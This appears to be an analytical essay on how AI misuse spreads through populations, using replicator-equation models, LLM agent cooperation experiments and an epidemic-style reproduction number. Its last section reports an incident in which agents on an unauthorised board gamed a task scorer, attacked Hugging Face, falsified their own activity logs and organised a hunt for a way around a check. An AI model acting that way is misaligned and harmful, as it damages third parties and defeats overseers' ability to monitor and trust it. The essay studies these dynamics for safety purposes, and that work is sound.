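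Multiplying one user's gain by the number of users produces a different error when that gain depends on how many others misuse the model. In a test, a lone misuser loses 0.2, and multiplying by 10,000 users gives a total loss of 2,000, which suggests that misuse will die out. That forecast is right if fewer than 25% of users misuse the model at the start. If more than 25% do, misuse spreads to everyone, and each user then earns 0.6 more than a non-misuser would.

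The effect of a small improvement in the tool also depends on the starting share. Suppose a new model cuts c from 0.2 to 0.1, which lowers the tipping point to 12.5%. If 5% of people misuse the old tool, misuse still dies out, but if 20% do, it takes over when it would otherwise have died out. Change is also slow near the tipping point, so monitoring could show an almost flat line just before misuse takes over. With the original values, a share of 26% grows by only 0.15 percentage points per unit of time, compared with 6.7 points at 60%.

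Misusers support one another partly by sharing tools. Keeping a jailbreak working is expensive if developers block each version within days. If a seller spends $10,000 a month on it, they must charge $1,000 each to break even with ten customers, but only $10 each with a thousand. Newcomers also save time on trial and error when users share methods for free, as Grok users did by coaching one another on prompts.

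Markets work in a similar way, because more offenders can support more specialised sellers. Herley and Florêncio describe experienced phishers who rent out servers and networks of hijacked computers to beginners. They suspect the sellers do this because phishing itself pays badly and beginners overestimate what they will earn. If so, phishing involves both mutual support and crowding, since newcomers make the services cheaper but compete for the same victims. With D(x) = −0.1 + 0.8x − x², for example, misuse dies out if it starts below about 16% and otherwise settles at about 64%.

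Overloaded defenders are another source of mutual support, because each attack uses up time or equipment that could have stopped a different one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a standard formula for missile defence in which the defender divides its interceptors equally among the incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, 60 interceptors give these results:

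| Missiles fired | Interceptors per missile | Chance that each missile gets through | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.6% | 0.16 |
| 20 | 3 | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 50% | 30 |

Suppose a defender has 60 interceptors, each with an independent 50% chance of stopping a missile, and splits them evenly among the incoming missiles. If an attacker fires 10 missiles, each faces six interceptors, and an average of about 0.16 missiles get through. If the attacker fires 60, each faces only one interceptor, and an average of 30 get through. Firing six times as many missiles therefore produces 192 times as many hits. A fraud team with time for only 60 checks a day would have the same problem if each check had an independent 50% chance of catching a fraud. An analyst who measured the success rate when attempts were few and multiplied it by a larger number of attempts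 would greatly underestimate the harm.

Mutual support can also sustain good behaviour. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models AI researchers who choose whether to follow a burdensome ethical norm. A group avoids the risk of a shared loss only if enough members follow it. Depending on the group's size, the burden and the risk, either the population always drifts towards ignoring the norm, or there is also a stable state in which some people follow it. The model concerns research ethics, but a norm against misuse could work in the same way.

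LaCroix and Mohseni also allow for mistakes. In their population of 100, a person who compares herself with someone else copies them 73% of the time if they earn 0.2 more than she does, and 27% of the time if they earn 0.2 less. Chance can therefore move a small population across a tipping point. This can't happen under the replicator equation, which assumes an infinitely large population where such accidents average out.

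### Attack and defence at a larger scale

The missile example holds the defence fixed, but defenders can also buy more equipment or use the same AI models as attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities that the defender doesn't know about. If a system contains N vulnerabilities, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes B, the expected number left for the attacker to use is:

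S = A × (N − B)/N

Suppose a system has 100 vulnerabilities, and the attacker and defender always find equal numbers of them. If each finds 20, the attacker has 16 usable vulnerabilities on average. This number peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 16 when each finds 80 and to zero when each finds all 100. At first, the two sides mostly find different vulnerabilities, so more searching helps the attacker. Later, the defender has found so many that the attacker has few left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

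In this model, the number of usable vulnerabilities depends heavily on the defender's response. When AI raises the attacker's discoveries from 20 to 80, usable vulnerabilities rise from 16 to 64 if the defender still finds 20, but stay at 16 if the defender also finds 80. Testing how well an AI model finds vulnerabilities can't show which outcome will occur, because it doesn't measure how quickly defenders adopt the model.

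The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody introduces new vulnerabilities. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find more of the same flaws, which favours the defender. New code favours the attacker, and defenders benefit in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also treats a vulnerability as closed once the defender finds it, but many organisations are slow to install updates.

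Attackers can still win at large scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile attacks to keep favouring the attacker as both sides grow, because a ship probably can't surround itself with enough interceptors to block every path. Phishing, which they leave to future work, may be closer to the missile case, because a company can't make every user immune to deception the way it can fix a software flaw for all of them. Automatic filters and limits on bank transfers could still protect people who believe a false message.

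### Users and institutions that adapt

Defenders may also change their rules in response to misuse. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models loan applicants and banks that use algorithms to choose among them. Banks set either a moderate or a high standard. Good applicants, who would repay, can apply as they are or pay to improve their application. Bad applicants can fake their information at a cost of 1 or improve their finances at a cost of 5. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant. A bank gains 10 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. Each group follows its own replicator equation. The payoff from faking depends on how many banks set each standard, and the banks' payoffs depend on how many applicants fake.

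If moderate banks can't detect faking and half the applicants are good, every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried leads to strict banks. Bad applicants then fake without success, and good applicants pay to meet a standard they shouldn't have to. If moderate banks can detect faking, 96% of starting points instead lead to moderate banks and honest improvement.

The prediction that every bad applicant fakes depends on Couto and colleagues' simplifying choice to leave out the option of applying without changing anything. Their appendix explains that if this option were included and banks were strict, bad applicants would choose it, because faking costs money and would fail anyway. This makes no difference to the banks or the good applicants, but it lowers the predicted share of fakers from 100% to zero. A model of this kind would therefore need to include the option if it were used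 to estimate how common misuse is.

In another version, strict banks tell rejected applicants how to qualify, and bad applicants who actually improve get a loan. From some starting points, the system then cycles. When most banks are moderate, bad applicants gain from faking, so more of them do it. Banks respond to their losses by becoming stricter, which makes honest improvement more rewarding, and they relax again once fewer applicants fake. When half the applicants are good, the system cycles around a point where 92% of banks are moderate and 20% of bad applicants fake. A single survey could therefore find a rate far above or below 20%, depending on when it was done.

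In this model, undetected faking can be more likely to persist when defenders respond faster. For one set of values, with 85% good applicants, 30% of starting points lead to persistent undetected faking at moderate banks if banks and applicants adapt equally fast, but 52% do if banks adapt five times as fast. This happens because fast banks can settle on a moderate standard before good applicants have improved their applications. Moderate banks then earn enough from good applicants to tolerate the losses from fakers. Couto and colleagues note that earlier work with a single decision-maker found that faster updating was safer, so the result may not apply to one company defending one AI system.

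### The misinformation model

*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the replicator equation to AI companies, users and government regulators. Each group has two options, and x, y and z are the shares choosing the first. The last column shows the extra payoff from the first option, which replaces D in that group's replicator equation.

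| Group | Options | Extra payoff from the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Companies (x) | Produce accurate or false information | y(R₁ + L₁) + zF(1 + α) − C₁ |
| Users (y) | Rely on AI information or not | x(V₁ + V₂) − V₂ − C₂ + L₂ |
| Regulators (z) | Regulate or not | xyR₂ + B + G − C₃ |

- For companies, R₁ is the revenue from accurate information that users rely on, and L₁ is the loss of reputation when users rely on false information. Regulators pay a reward F for accuracy and impose a fine αF for falsehood. Accuracy costs C₁.
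- For users, V₁ is the value of accurate information, V₂ the harm from false information, C₂ the cost of relying on AI and L₂ the loss from going without it.
- For regulators, R₂ is the benefit when users rely on accurate information under regulation, B the direct benefit of regulating, G the loss from failing to regulate and C₃ the cost of regulation.

The model has eight equilibria in which all members of each group make the same choice. In the best one, companies are accurate, users rely on them and regulators regulate. It is stable, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance, if three conditions hold:

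- F(1 + α) + L₁ + R₁ > C₁
- L₂ + V₁ > C₂
- B + G + R₂ > C₃

In one of the worst equilibria, companies always produce false information, users rely on it and nobody regulates. This is stable if accuracy costs companies more than R₁ + L₁, users would lose more by going without AI than by relying on false information, and regulation costs more than B + G.

In Li and colleagues' model, a large enough reward and fine can make accuracy profitable for companies without market incentives, because the terms in the companies' condition are added together. In their simulation of the best outcome, F(1 + α) is 15 and C₁ is 10. Their conditions therefore don't support their general conclusion that neither regulation nor market incentives can curb misinformation alone.

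For smaller fines, the equations have a tipping point. Suppose all regulators regulate, the reward and fine add up to 3, accuracy costs 10, and R₁ + L₁ is 14. Accuracy is then profitable only if more than half of users rely on AI information. If users rely on it only when enough companies are accurate, both a trusted, accurate industry and a distrusted, inaccurate one can be stable. A temporary subsidy or a well-publicised scandal could move the industry from one state to the other.

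The model's main weakness is its assumption that false information earns companies nothing, even when users believe it. In the model, companies provide false information only to avoid the cost of being accurate. This may describe a careless chatbot company, but not a fraudster or a propagandist, who profits when people believe a lie. If companies earned an amount K whenever users relied on false information, the first condition for the best outcome would become F(1 + α) + L₁ + R₁ − K > C₁, so rewards and fines would have to be larger.

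Li and colleagues' description of one simulation also contradicts their equations. They report that companies switch to accurate information while users stop relying on it, but with the stated values, the equations lead to companies giving false information and users relying on it. This looks like a labelling mistake and does not affect the stability conditions above.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

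The most serious objection to all these models is that researchers have rarely measured the payoffs. Li and colleagues and Couto and colleagues chose theirs for illustration, and Herley and Florêncio do not try to estimate the size of their pool. Different payoffs can change the kind of outcome as well as its size. If D falls as misuse spreads, the population may settle at an intermediate level of misuse, but if D rises, the same starting point may lead to no misuse or to universal misuse. Until someone measures D, these models are better for working out what could happen than for predicting how much misuse there will be.

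Counts of misusers over time give some information about the shape of D. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of misuse, log(x/(1 − x)), grow at a rate equal to D. If the extra payoff were constant, a share that rose from 10% to 20% in one year would reach 36% the next. Reaching only 30% would suggest crowding, and reaching 45% would suggest mutual support. A new model or a police operation in the second year could produce the same patterns, so this evidence is weak unless other conditions stayed much the same.

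Counts alone also can't show how large the payoff is. Misuse may grow slowly because the payoff is small, or because people respond slowly to a large one. *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by observing a population under several known payoff rules. Its method estimates how readily people change their behaviour, then forecasts what they will do under a new rule by assuming that this readiness stays the same. The forecast is reliable only if the new incentives resemble some combination of those already observed. The paper tests the method on simulated games and on data about trending YouTube videos.

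A change that adds a known cost to misuse could serve the same purpose. Suppose a platform introduces an identity check that costs each misuser $10 a month to get round, and the monthly growth in log-odds falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Each dollar of cost therefore lowers the growth rate by 0.02, so the extra payoff from misuse before the check was worth about $15 a month. Repeating this at different levels of misuse would show whether D rises or falls as misuse becomes more common. Introducing the check in some regions before others would help researchers separate its effect from those of other changes.

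Data on what offenders earn and spend would be more direct evidence. Seized accounts, court records and cryptocurrency payments could show how earnings per person change with the number of offenders. Prices for stolen accounts and hacking tools would show whether a larger market lowers costs, and police or company records could show how the chance of getting caught changes with the number of cases. All these sources overrepresent offenders who got caught or used traceable payments. Experiments with language-model agents avoid this bias because researchers set the payoffs, but for the same reason they can't show what real offenders earn.

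Surveys of victims are unreliable when few people have been victims. Herley and Florêncio cite an American government survey that excluded one person's claim to have lost $485,000 because it seemed inconsistent with the rest of the interview. Including it would have raised the estimate of national losses from identity theft from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. Another survey's estimate of $367 million in phishing losses was based on about three victims. Even an accurate survey would measure victims' losses, which can differ greatly from attackers' gains. Those losses are needed to estimate harm, but estimating D requires the attackers' gains and costs.

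## How users' choice of AI agents changes a population

Users of AI agents choose a model and give it instructions. If they copy whichever combination earns the most, the population of agents can become more aggressive even though no developer has changed a model. A test of one model can't detect this, so Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who compare results and tend to copy those who do better. When the agents interacted in groups of 64, most users ended up giving selfish instructions, and almost everyone did badly.

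The paper's main example is an online service that many AI assistants use at once. Each user benefits if their own assistant sends as many requests as it can, but if every assistant does so, the service slows down for everyone. Willis and colleagues cite a real case in which programs collecting AI training data sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went offline.

### The three games

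Each game lasts 20 rounds. In every round, each agent either cooperates, which helps the group, or defects, which helps itself. The agents are anonymous and can't communicate. Each one sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, each agent contributes one unit or keeps it. Contributions double in value, and all the agents share the result equally. If everyone contributes, each gets 2 per round. If nobody does, each gets 1.
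- In the collective-risk game, every agent receives 2 if at least half of them contribute a unit. Those who don't contribute keep their unit in either case.
- In the common-pool game, agents harvest a shared stock, such as a forest. With n agents, a restrained agent takes 1/(2n) of the stock and a greedy one takes 1/n. If all are restrained, they take half of the stock and it grows back fully. If half are greedy, it shrinks to 62.5% of its starting size after one round and to 42% after two. If all are greedy in the first round, nothing is left to grow back.

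Welfare is the total payoff of the group, on a scale from 0% (the lowest total possible in that game) to 100% (the highest).

### From an instruction to a program

The experiment used three smaller, cheaper models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model first read the rules of a game and described a strategy in ordinary language. The prompt specified either a collective strategy, described as "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", or a selfish one, described as "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". The same model then turned its description into a short computer program, which played the game. Each model produced 128 strategies per word for each game. This gave 512 strategies for each combination of model, strategy type (collective or selfish) and game, and 9,216 in total.

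Because the model writes each strategy in advance, researchers query it twice per strategy instead of once per move, so they can simulate groups of hundreds of agents. Each strategy is a program, which a developer can read before anyone uses it. For example, the selfish GPT strategy closest to that model's average in the public goods game contributes only after at least half of the other agents have contributed for two rounds in a row. After two consecutive rounds below half, it never contributes again. If every agent in a group follows this strategy, none contributes in the first two rounds, so none ever contributes.

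The drawback is that these agents can't revise their strategies during a game. A program responds to what the other players do, but only in ways its code already covers.

### Two tests for developers

The first analysis, behavioural fingerprinting, shows how a model interprets an instruction. Willis and colleagues ran every program on all 5,461 possible histories in a seven-round game with four players. The table gives the average rate of cooperation, first with a collective instruction and then with a selfish one.

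| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

All three models respond to the instruction in the intended direction, but Gemini's collective strategies cooperate less than the other two models' in every game. In the common-pool game, however, the word "collective" led all three models to write strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A developer could fix a problem like this before release.

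The second analysis, self-play, mixes one model's collective and selfish strategies in different proportions, in groups of 4 to 256. A developer can use it to find how many selfish users a group can contain before everyone suffers. In the public goods game, welfare with Claude or GPT collapses when the share of collective strategies falls to around 40%, while Gemini does fairly well even when all the strategies are selfish. In the common-pool game, Gemini does well in any group of four, but a group of 64 reaches only 50% welfare even if every user gives a collective instruction, so a developer who tested only small groups would miss this failure.

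Both tests are cheap. Generating all the strategies took one to two days, and each analysis took a few hours on an ordinary server.

### How users copy one another

The third analysis, cultural evolution, is the one that deals with a changing population. Each of the 512 users has one of six combinations of model and instruction. In each generation, users play at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user i then looks at one other user, j, chosen at random, and copies j's combination with probability:

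P(i copies j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly payoffs influence the decision to copy. The main experiment uses β = 1, which gives a user a 50% chance of copying someone who earned the same, a 55% chance if that person earned 0.2 more, and a 45% chance if they earned 0.2 less. This rule is a noisy form of the imitation behind the replicator equation.

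Small differences in payoff accumulate over many generations. If there were only two combinations of model and instruction, and one had a constant payoff advantage of 0.05, its share of users would grow from 10% to 90% in about 175 of the 2,000 generations in each run. In each generation, each user also has a 0.25% chance of randomly changing model and the same chance of randomly changing instruction, so no combination disappears for good. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

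This analysis is for people who design systems in which many agents will interact. It shows which combinations users would drift towards, but not how soon, because a generation doesn't correspond to any number of days or months.

### Groups of four and groups of 64

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
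| Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with collective instructions, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Most common combination, groups of 64 | GPT, selfish (65%) | GPT, selfish (80%) | Claude, selfish (38%) |

The 23% in the collective-risk game is as bad a result as the other two, because welfare would be 24% if nobody in a group of 64 ever contributed. Welfare can fall below that, and is lowest when 31 agents contribute and the group still misses its target of 32.

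Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them, by chance, consist entirely of cooperative agents. If half of all users give collective instructions, then in a group of four, a collective user's three partners will all do the same about one time in eight. In a group of 64, that practically never happens. Users in the fully cooperative groups earn more, and others copy them.

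Each agent's influence on its group is probably a more important reason than luck. If luck were the main reason, cooperation should weaken when users play more games per generation, because good and bad groups would average out. But welfare in groups of four hardly changed, at 63%, 57% and 90%, when the minimum rose from four games to 16. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. Each agent in a group of four also observes only three others, so one agent's contribution can trigger more contributions from strategies that respond to the number of cooperators.

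The difference between small and large groups holds for other values of β. In groups of 64, welfare is 19% to 26% with β = 0.25 and 1% to 24% with β = 4. In groups of four, it stays between 49% and 94%.

### Games between two players

Cooperation did better in an earlier experiment with pairs of agents. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

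This study used a Moran process instead of imitation. At each step, one of the 12 players is copied, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces a player chosen at random. This continues until all 12 have the same attitude. If attitude didn't affect payoffs, all 12 players would end up aggressive in 33% of runs that start with four aggressive players, and in 67% of runs that start with eight.

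Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both studies used three styles of prompt, so the table shows the range of results across models and prompts. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

| Aggressive players at the start | Errors | Aggression takes over: Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Aggression takes over: Zúñiga Bolívar |
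|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 4% to 19% | 2% to 27% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% | 15% to 37% | 14% to 40% |
| 8 of 12 | None | 35% to 66% | 12% to 65% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 41% to 63% | 52% to 77% |

With newer models, aggression was still at a disadvantage when it started with four players and nobody made errors. Cooperation was the most common outcome for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality was the most common for the other two. Aggression did better than chance mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, when there were errors and aggressive players already had a majority. Errors help aggression because a player can't tell whether its opponent defected on purpose.

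Zúñiga Bolívar simulated selection 500 times per condition but had each model write only one set of 75 strategies per prompt. The results therefore show precisely how selection affects those strategies, but another set from the same model might behave differently.

Two-player games favour cooperation because a player can punish an opponent who defects, but in a group of 64 anonymous agents, withholding cooperation hurts everyone equally. The studies also used different selection rules, so group size may not explain the whole difference between their results.

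Cooperation may also have won partly because the models were bad at writing aggressive strategies. When Zúñiga Bolívar asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its strategies, the average payoff of the aggressive strategies rose from 61% to 91% of that of the cooperative ones. In runs that started with four players and had no errors, aggression then took over 23% of the time instead of 2%. Cooperation's advantage could therefore shrink if later models write better aggressive strategies without this help.

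### The size of the population

The number of users who compare results matters separately from the size of the groups in which their agents meet. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varies the population size but keeps every group at six members. Each agent starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions total less than 120, all six lose their remaining units with probability p. In this study, five deployed models chose every move themselves, without first writing a program.

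Within a group, agents that contribute less earn more on average, unless p is 1 and the group misses its target. Suppose p = 0.9, five agents contribute 20 each and the sixth contributes 18, so the group misses its target by 2. The sixth agent has a 10% chance of keeping its remaining 22 units, so its expected payoff is 2.2, compared with 2.0 for each of the others. If all six had contributed 20, each would have kept 20.

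If the population consists of one group, users see only that the agent that caused the failure earned more than the others (2.2 against 2.0), so they copy it. In a larger population, they can also see groups in which everyone earned 20. In the simulation, selection in a population of six favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. At p = 0.9, the resulting populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if users had picked models at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes almost exactly its fair share, when p was 0.5 or 0.9. The favoured model changed at a population of only seven or eight users.

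These results are compatible with those for groups of 64, where the number of users stayed at 512 and larger groups made each agent's contribution matter less. In this case, group size stayed the same and users gained more examples to compare. The ranking changed when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models or made users less responsive to payoffs, so a developer can't assume that users will favour the same model after a competitor enters or leaves the market.

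Mixing models can also cause failures that tests of each model alone would miss. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in 11 of 30 games, because the Qwen agent usually stopped contributing in the last round.

### Selfish instructions are not malicious misuse

Someone who gives an agent a selfish instruction isn't misusing it. Asking an assistant for the best result for oneself is normal, and defecting is within the rules of all these games. Selfish instructions also don't always do harm. With β = 4 and groups of four, only 12% of users in the common-pool game still gave collective instructions, but welfare was 94%. This was because most of the others used Gemini, whose selfish strategies preserve the stock in small groups. The experiment measures damage to shared resources, not fraud or attacks.

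To study fraud with this method, researchers would have to add victims to the games. Only the players gain or lose in them, so money stolen from an outsider would count as an increase in welfare. The payoffs would also need to reflect what frauds earn, how often they fail and what happens to people who get caught. The games would also need defenders who respond as fraud spreads.

The simulation would also have to include refusals, because they are part of what researchers need to measure in a test of misuse. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics who could share or hide their findings. Willis and colleagues therefore changed the scenario to commercial engineering, which was reasonable in a study of strategy.

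Fraud is also much rarer than selfishness. Among 512 users, the random changes of instruction alone would affect about one user per generation. If only one person in 10,000 would ever attempt fraud, those changes would produce far too many fraudsters. A realistic simulation would need many more users, most of whom never consider fraud, and would have to account for criminals hiding or exaggerating their earnings.

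With these changes, the method could show whether a safeguard prevents misuse or moves it to another model. Suppose honest work earns $100 a day, fraud with model A earns $200, and fraud with model B earns $50 because B refuses most requests. Fraud would decline if B were the only model, but when A is also available, fraudsters switch to it. B's developer would see less misuse on its own service, although total misuse might hardly change.

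### Whether simulated populations behave like real ones

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. One is selection pressure, where competition among developers and users can favour agents with undesirable behaviour. The paper's recommendations include testing models against diverse partners, simulating selection pressures, and studying how well these simulations match real deployments. The experiments above largely cover the first two recommendations, but don't include a comparison with real users' choices.

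Other studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that the match would be close. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which companies race to develop AI. Unsafe development is faster, but it increases the chance that the winner loses everything. An evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices 99.2% of the time at low risk, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. When Pham and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B play a version described as a technology race, it made no unsafe choices at any level of risk. When they kept the rules but changed the story, the rate ranged from zero to about 33%.

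Pham and colleagues don't regard this as a failed prediction, because the evolutionary model describes what spreads after many rounds of selection, while the experiment records how one language model responds to a prompt. Qwen2.5-7B is also small, and although it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, it worked out the effect of a move only 22% of the time. The result is still a reason not to use an evolutionary prediction as an estimate of what agents will do when people first deploy them.

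A model that can identify the higher-paying plan may not act on that answer. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, three of the five models usually answered correctly when asked which of two plans would pay more, and they changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. A strategy that a model writes in advance could likewise differ from the moves it makes when it chooses them one at a time, and none of these studies compares the two for the same model.

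Simulations that use AI agents in place of people can also mislead when researchers choose the model that best matches human results. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models instead of people. They tried nine models and continued with a version of Llama 4, because its overall rate of cooperation was closest to the human one. In both populations, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Because of how they chose the model, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the agents behave like people.

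Cooperation varied much more among people than among the Llama agents. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points. The agents averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. If cooperation rates in both groups followed a bell curve, about 6% of people would cooperate in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with 0.3% of agents. Misuse usually comes from a small minority, so a simulation that gets the average roughly right could underestimate the number of extreme individuals by a factor of 20. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random brought some results closer to the human ones, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people.

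Pham and colleagues found a similar difference with newer models. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices 54% of the time, close to the human rate of 56%. People's choices depended mainly on what their opponent had just done, but no single factor predicted the model's choices well, so the two rates could easily diverge if the rules or incentives changed.

### What keeps users from switching

Willis and colleagues note that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and all preferences unrelated to payoff. In the simulation, users copy the model and the instruction together. In practice, moving to another company's model may require a new subscription and time to set it up, but changing an instruction only requires writing a sentence. Switching costs would therefore probably slow the spread of a popular model more than the spread of selfish instructions, so they offer little protection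 against the worst outcomes.

Moral preferences could offer more protection. If half of all users always gave collective instructions because they thought it was right, the public goods groups using Claude or GPT would usually stay above the 40% level at which welfare collapses. The experiment also has no neutral instruction, although many people probably give an assistant a task without saying whose interests should come first. In the 2025 study, neutral strategies behaved much like cooperative ones. If that also holds in large groups, users who give no such instruction would help keep the population cooperative.

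The formula also assumes that users learn one another's payoffs accurately, but a user whose assistant is slow may not know whether the cause is the model, the instruction or other users' agents. Such mistakes would make copying more random, as lowering β does, and lowering β raised welfare only slightly in groups of 64.

The agents in this simulation never communicate with each other. In a real deployment they might, and harmful behaviour could then pass from one agent to another without any user choosing it.

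## How harmful behaviour passes from agent to agent

Transmission happens between agents, unlike imitation by users. One agent reads a message, file or piece of code from another and then does something it would not otherwise have done. The number of agents causing harm can therefore far exceed the number of people who intended harm. In laboratory work, researchers have also built prompts that get a model to repeat them in its output, which passes them on to the next agent that reads it.

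### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure how fast a disease spreads by the average number of people each infected person infects. For agents, the reproduction number is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes a behaviour:

reproduction number = contacts per hour × chance of transmission per contact × hours active

Suppose an affected agent runs for four hours and contacts five others an hour, with a 10% chance of passing on the behaviour at each contact. It affects two others on average, so the reproduction number is 2. Those two affect four, and the tenth round adds 1,024. Growth slows as affected agents increasingly contact one another. If all agents are equally likely to meet, the standard epidemic formula predicts that the behaviour eventually reaches about 80% of them.

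If half the agents are resistant, half the contacts have no effect, so a reproduction number of 2 falls to 1 and growth stops. In general, the share of agents that must be resistant to stop growth is 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number without resistance. For R = 5, this share is 80%.

Running agents for less time also stops the spread. If each agent runs for 1.5 hours instead of four, the reproduction number is 0.75 and the behaviour dies out after reaching an average of four agents, including the first. A test of a single agent would give a score of 10% for either running time, even though the behaviour spreads to most of the population when agents run for four hours and disappears when they run for 1.5.

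On a shared message board, one post can reach hundreds of agents. If 500 agents read a post and 10% act on it, 50 take up the behaviour in a single step. The post also stays readable after the agent that wrote it has stopped running, so the relevant period for estimating spread is how long the post stays up.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No user asked for the attack, so it was not misuse in the usual sense, and a count of malicious users would have missed it.

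These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes.

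The main board began on 8 July, when an agent asked for help with a task it had found impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many had impossible tasks too, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. They turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced it and posted the result. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment for unknown reasons. The formula predicts such a drop when active time falls, but agents may also have lost interest because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer.

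The figures may not apply to AI products on the market. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, and one internal research model was mainly responsible. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If they had also stopped the agents, the chance of transmission and the active time would have been lower.

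### What the agents passed on

The agents passed on goals as well as techniques. About ten hours after the board began, its founder sent its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The notes included the claim that the scorer would reject answers obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the new agent accepted the claim and organised hundreds of other agents to look for a way round the supposed check.

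This agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with this agent. The reproduction number is an average, so it does not show such differences between agents. Stopping one coordinator early could prevent far more transmission than stopping a typical agent.

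A technique seems to have spread further when it was easy to copy. At least three agents apparently found ways to falsify parts of their own activity records before another agent published a method with ready-made code. The earlier methods did not spread, but other agents soon reproduced the published one and improved it. At least 96 transcripts eventually contained falsified entries, although all those that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small tests.

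Restraint could also pass from one agent to another. One agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. But such objections rarely limited what the agents did, and the agent that objected was probably also involved in the attack.

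### Contagion or common causes

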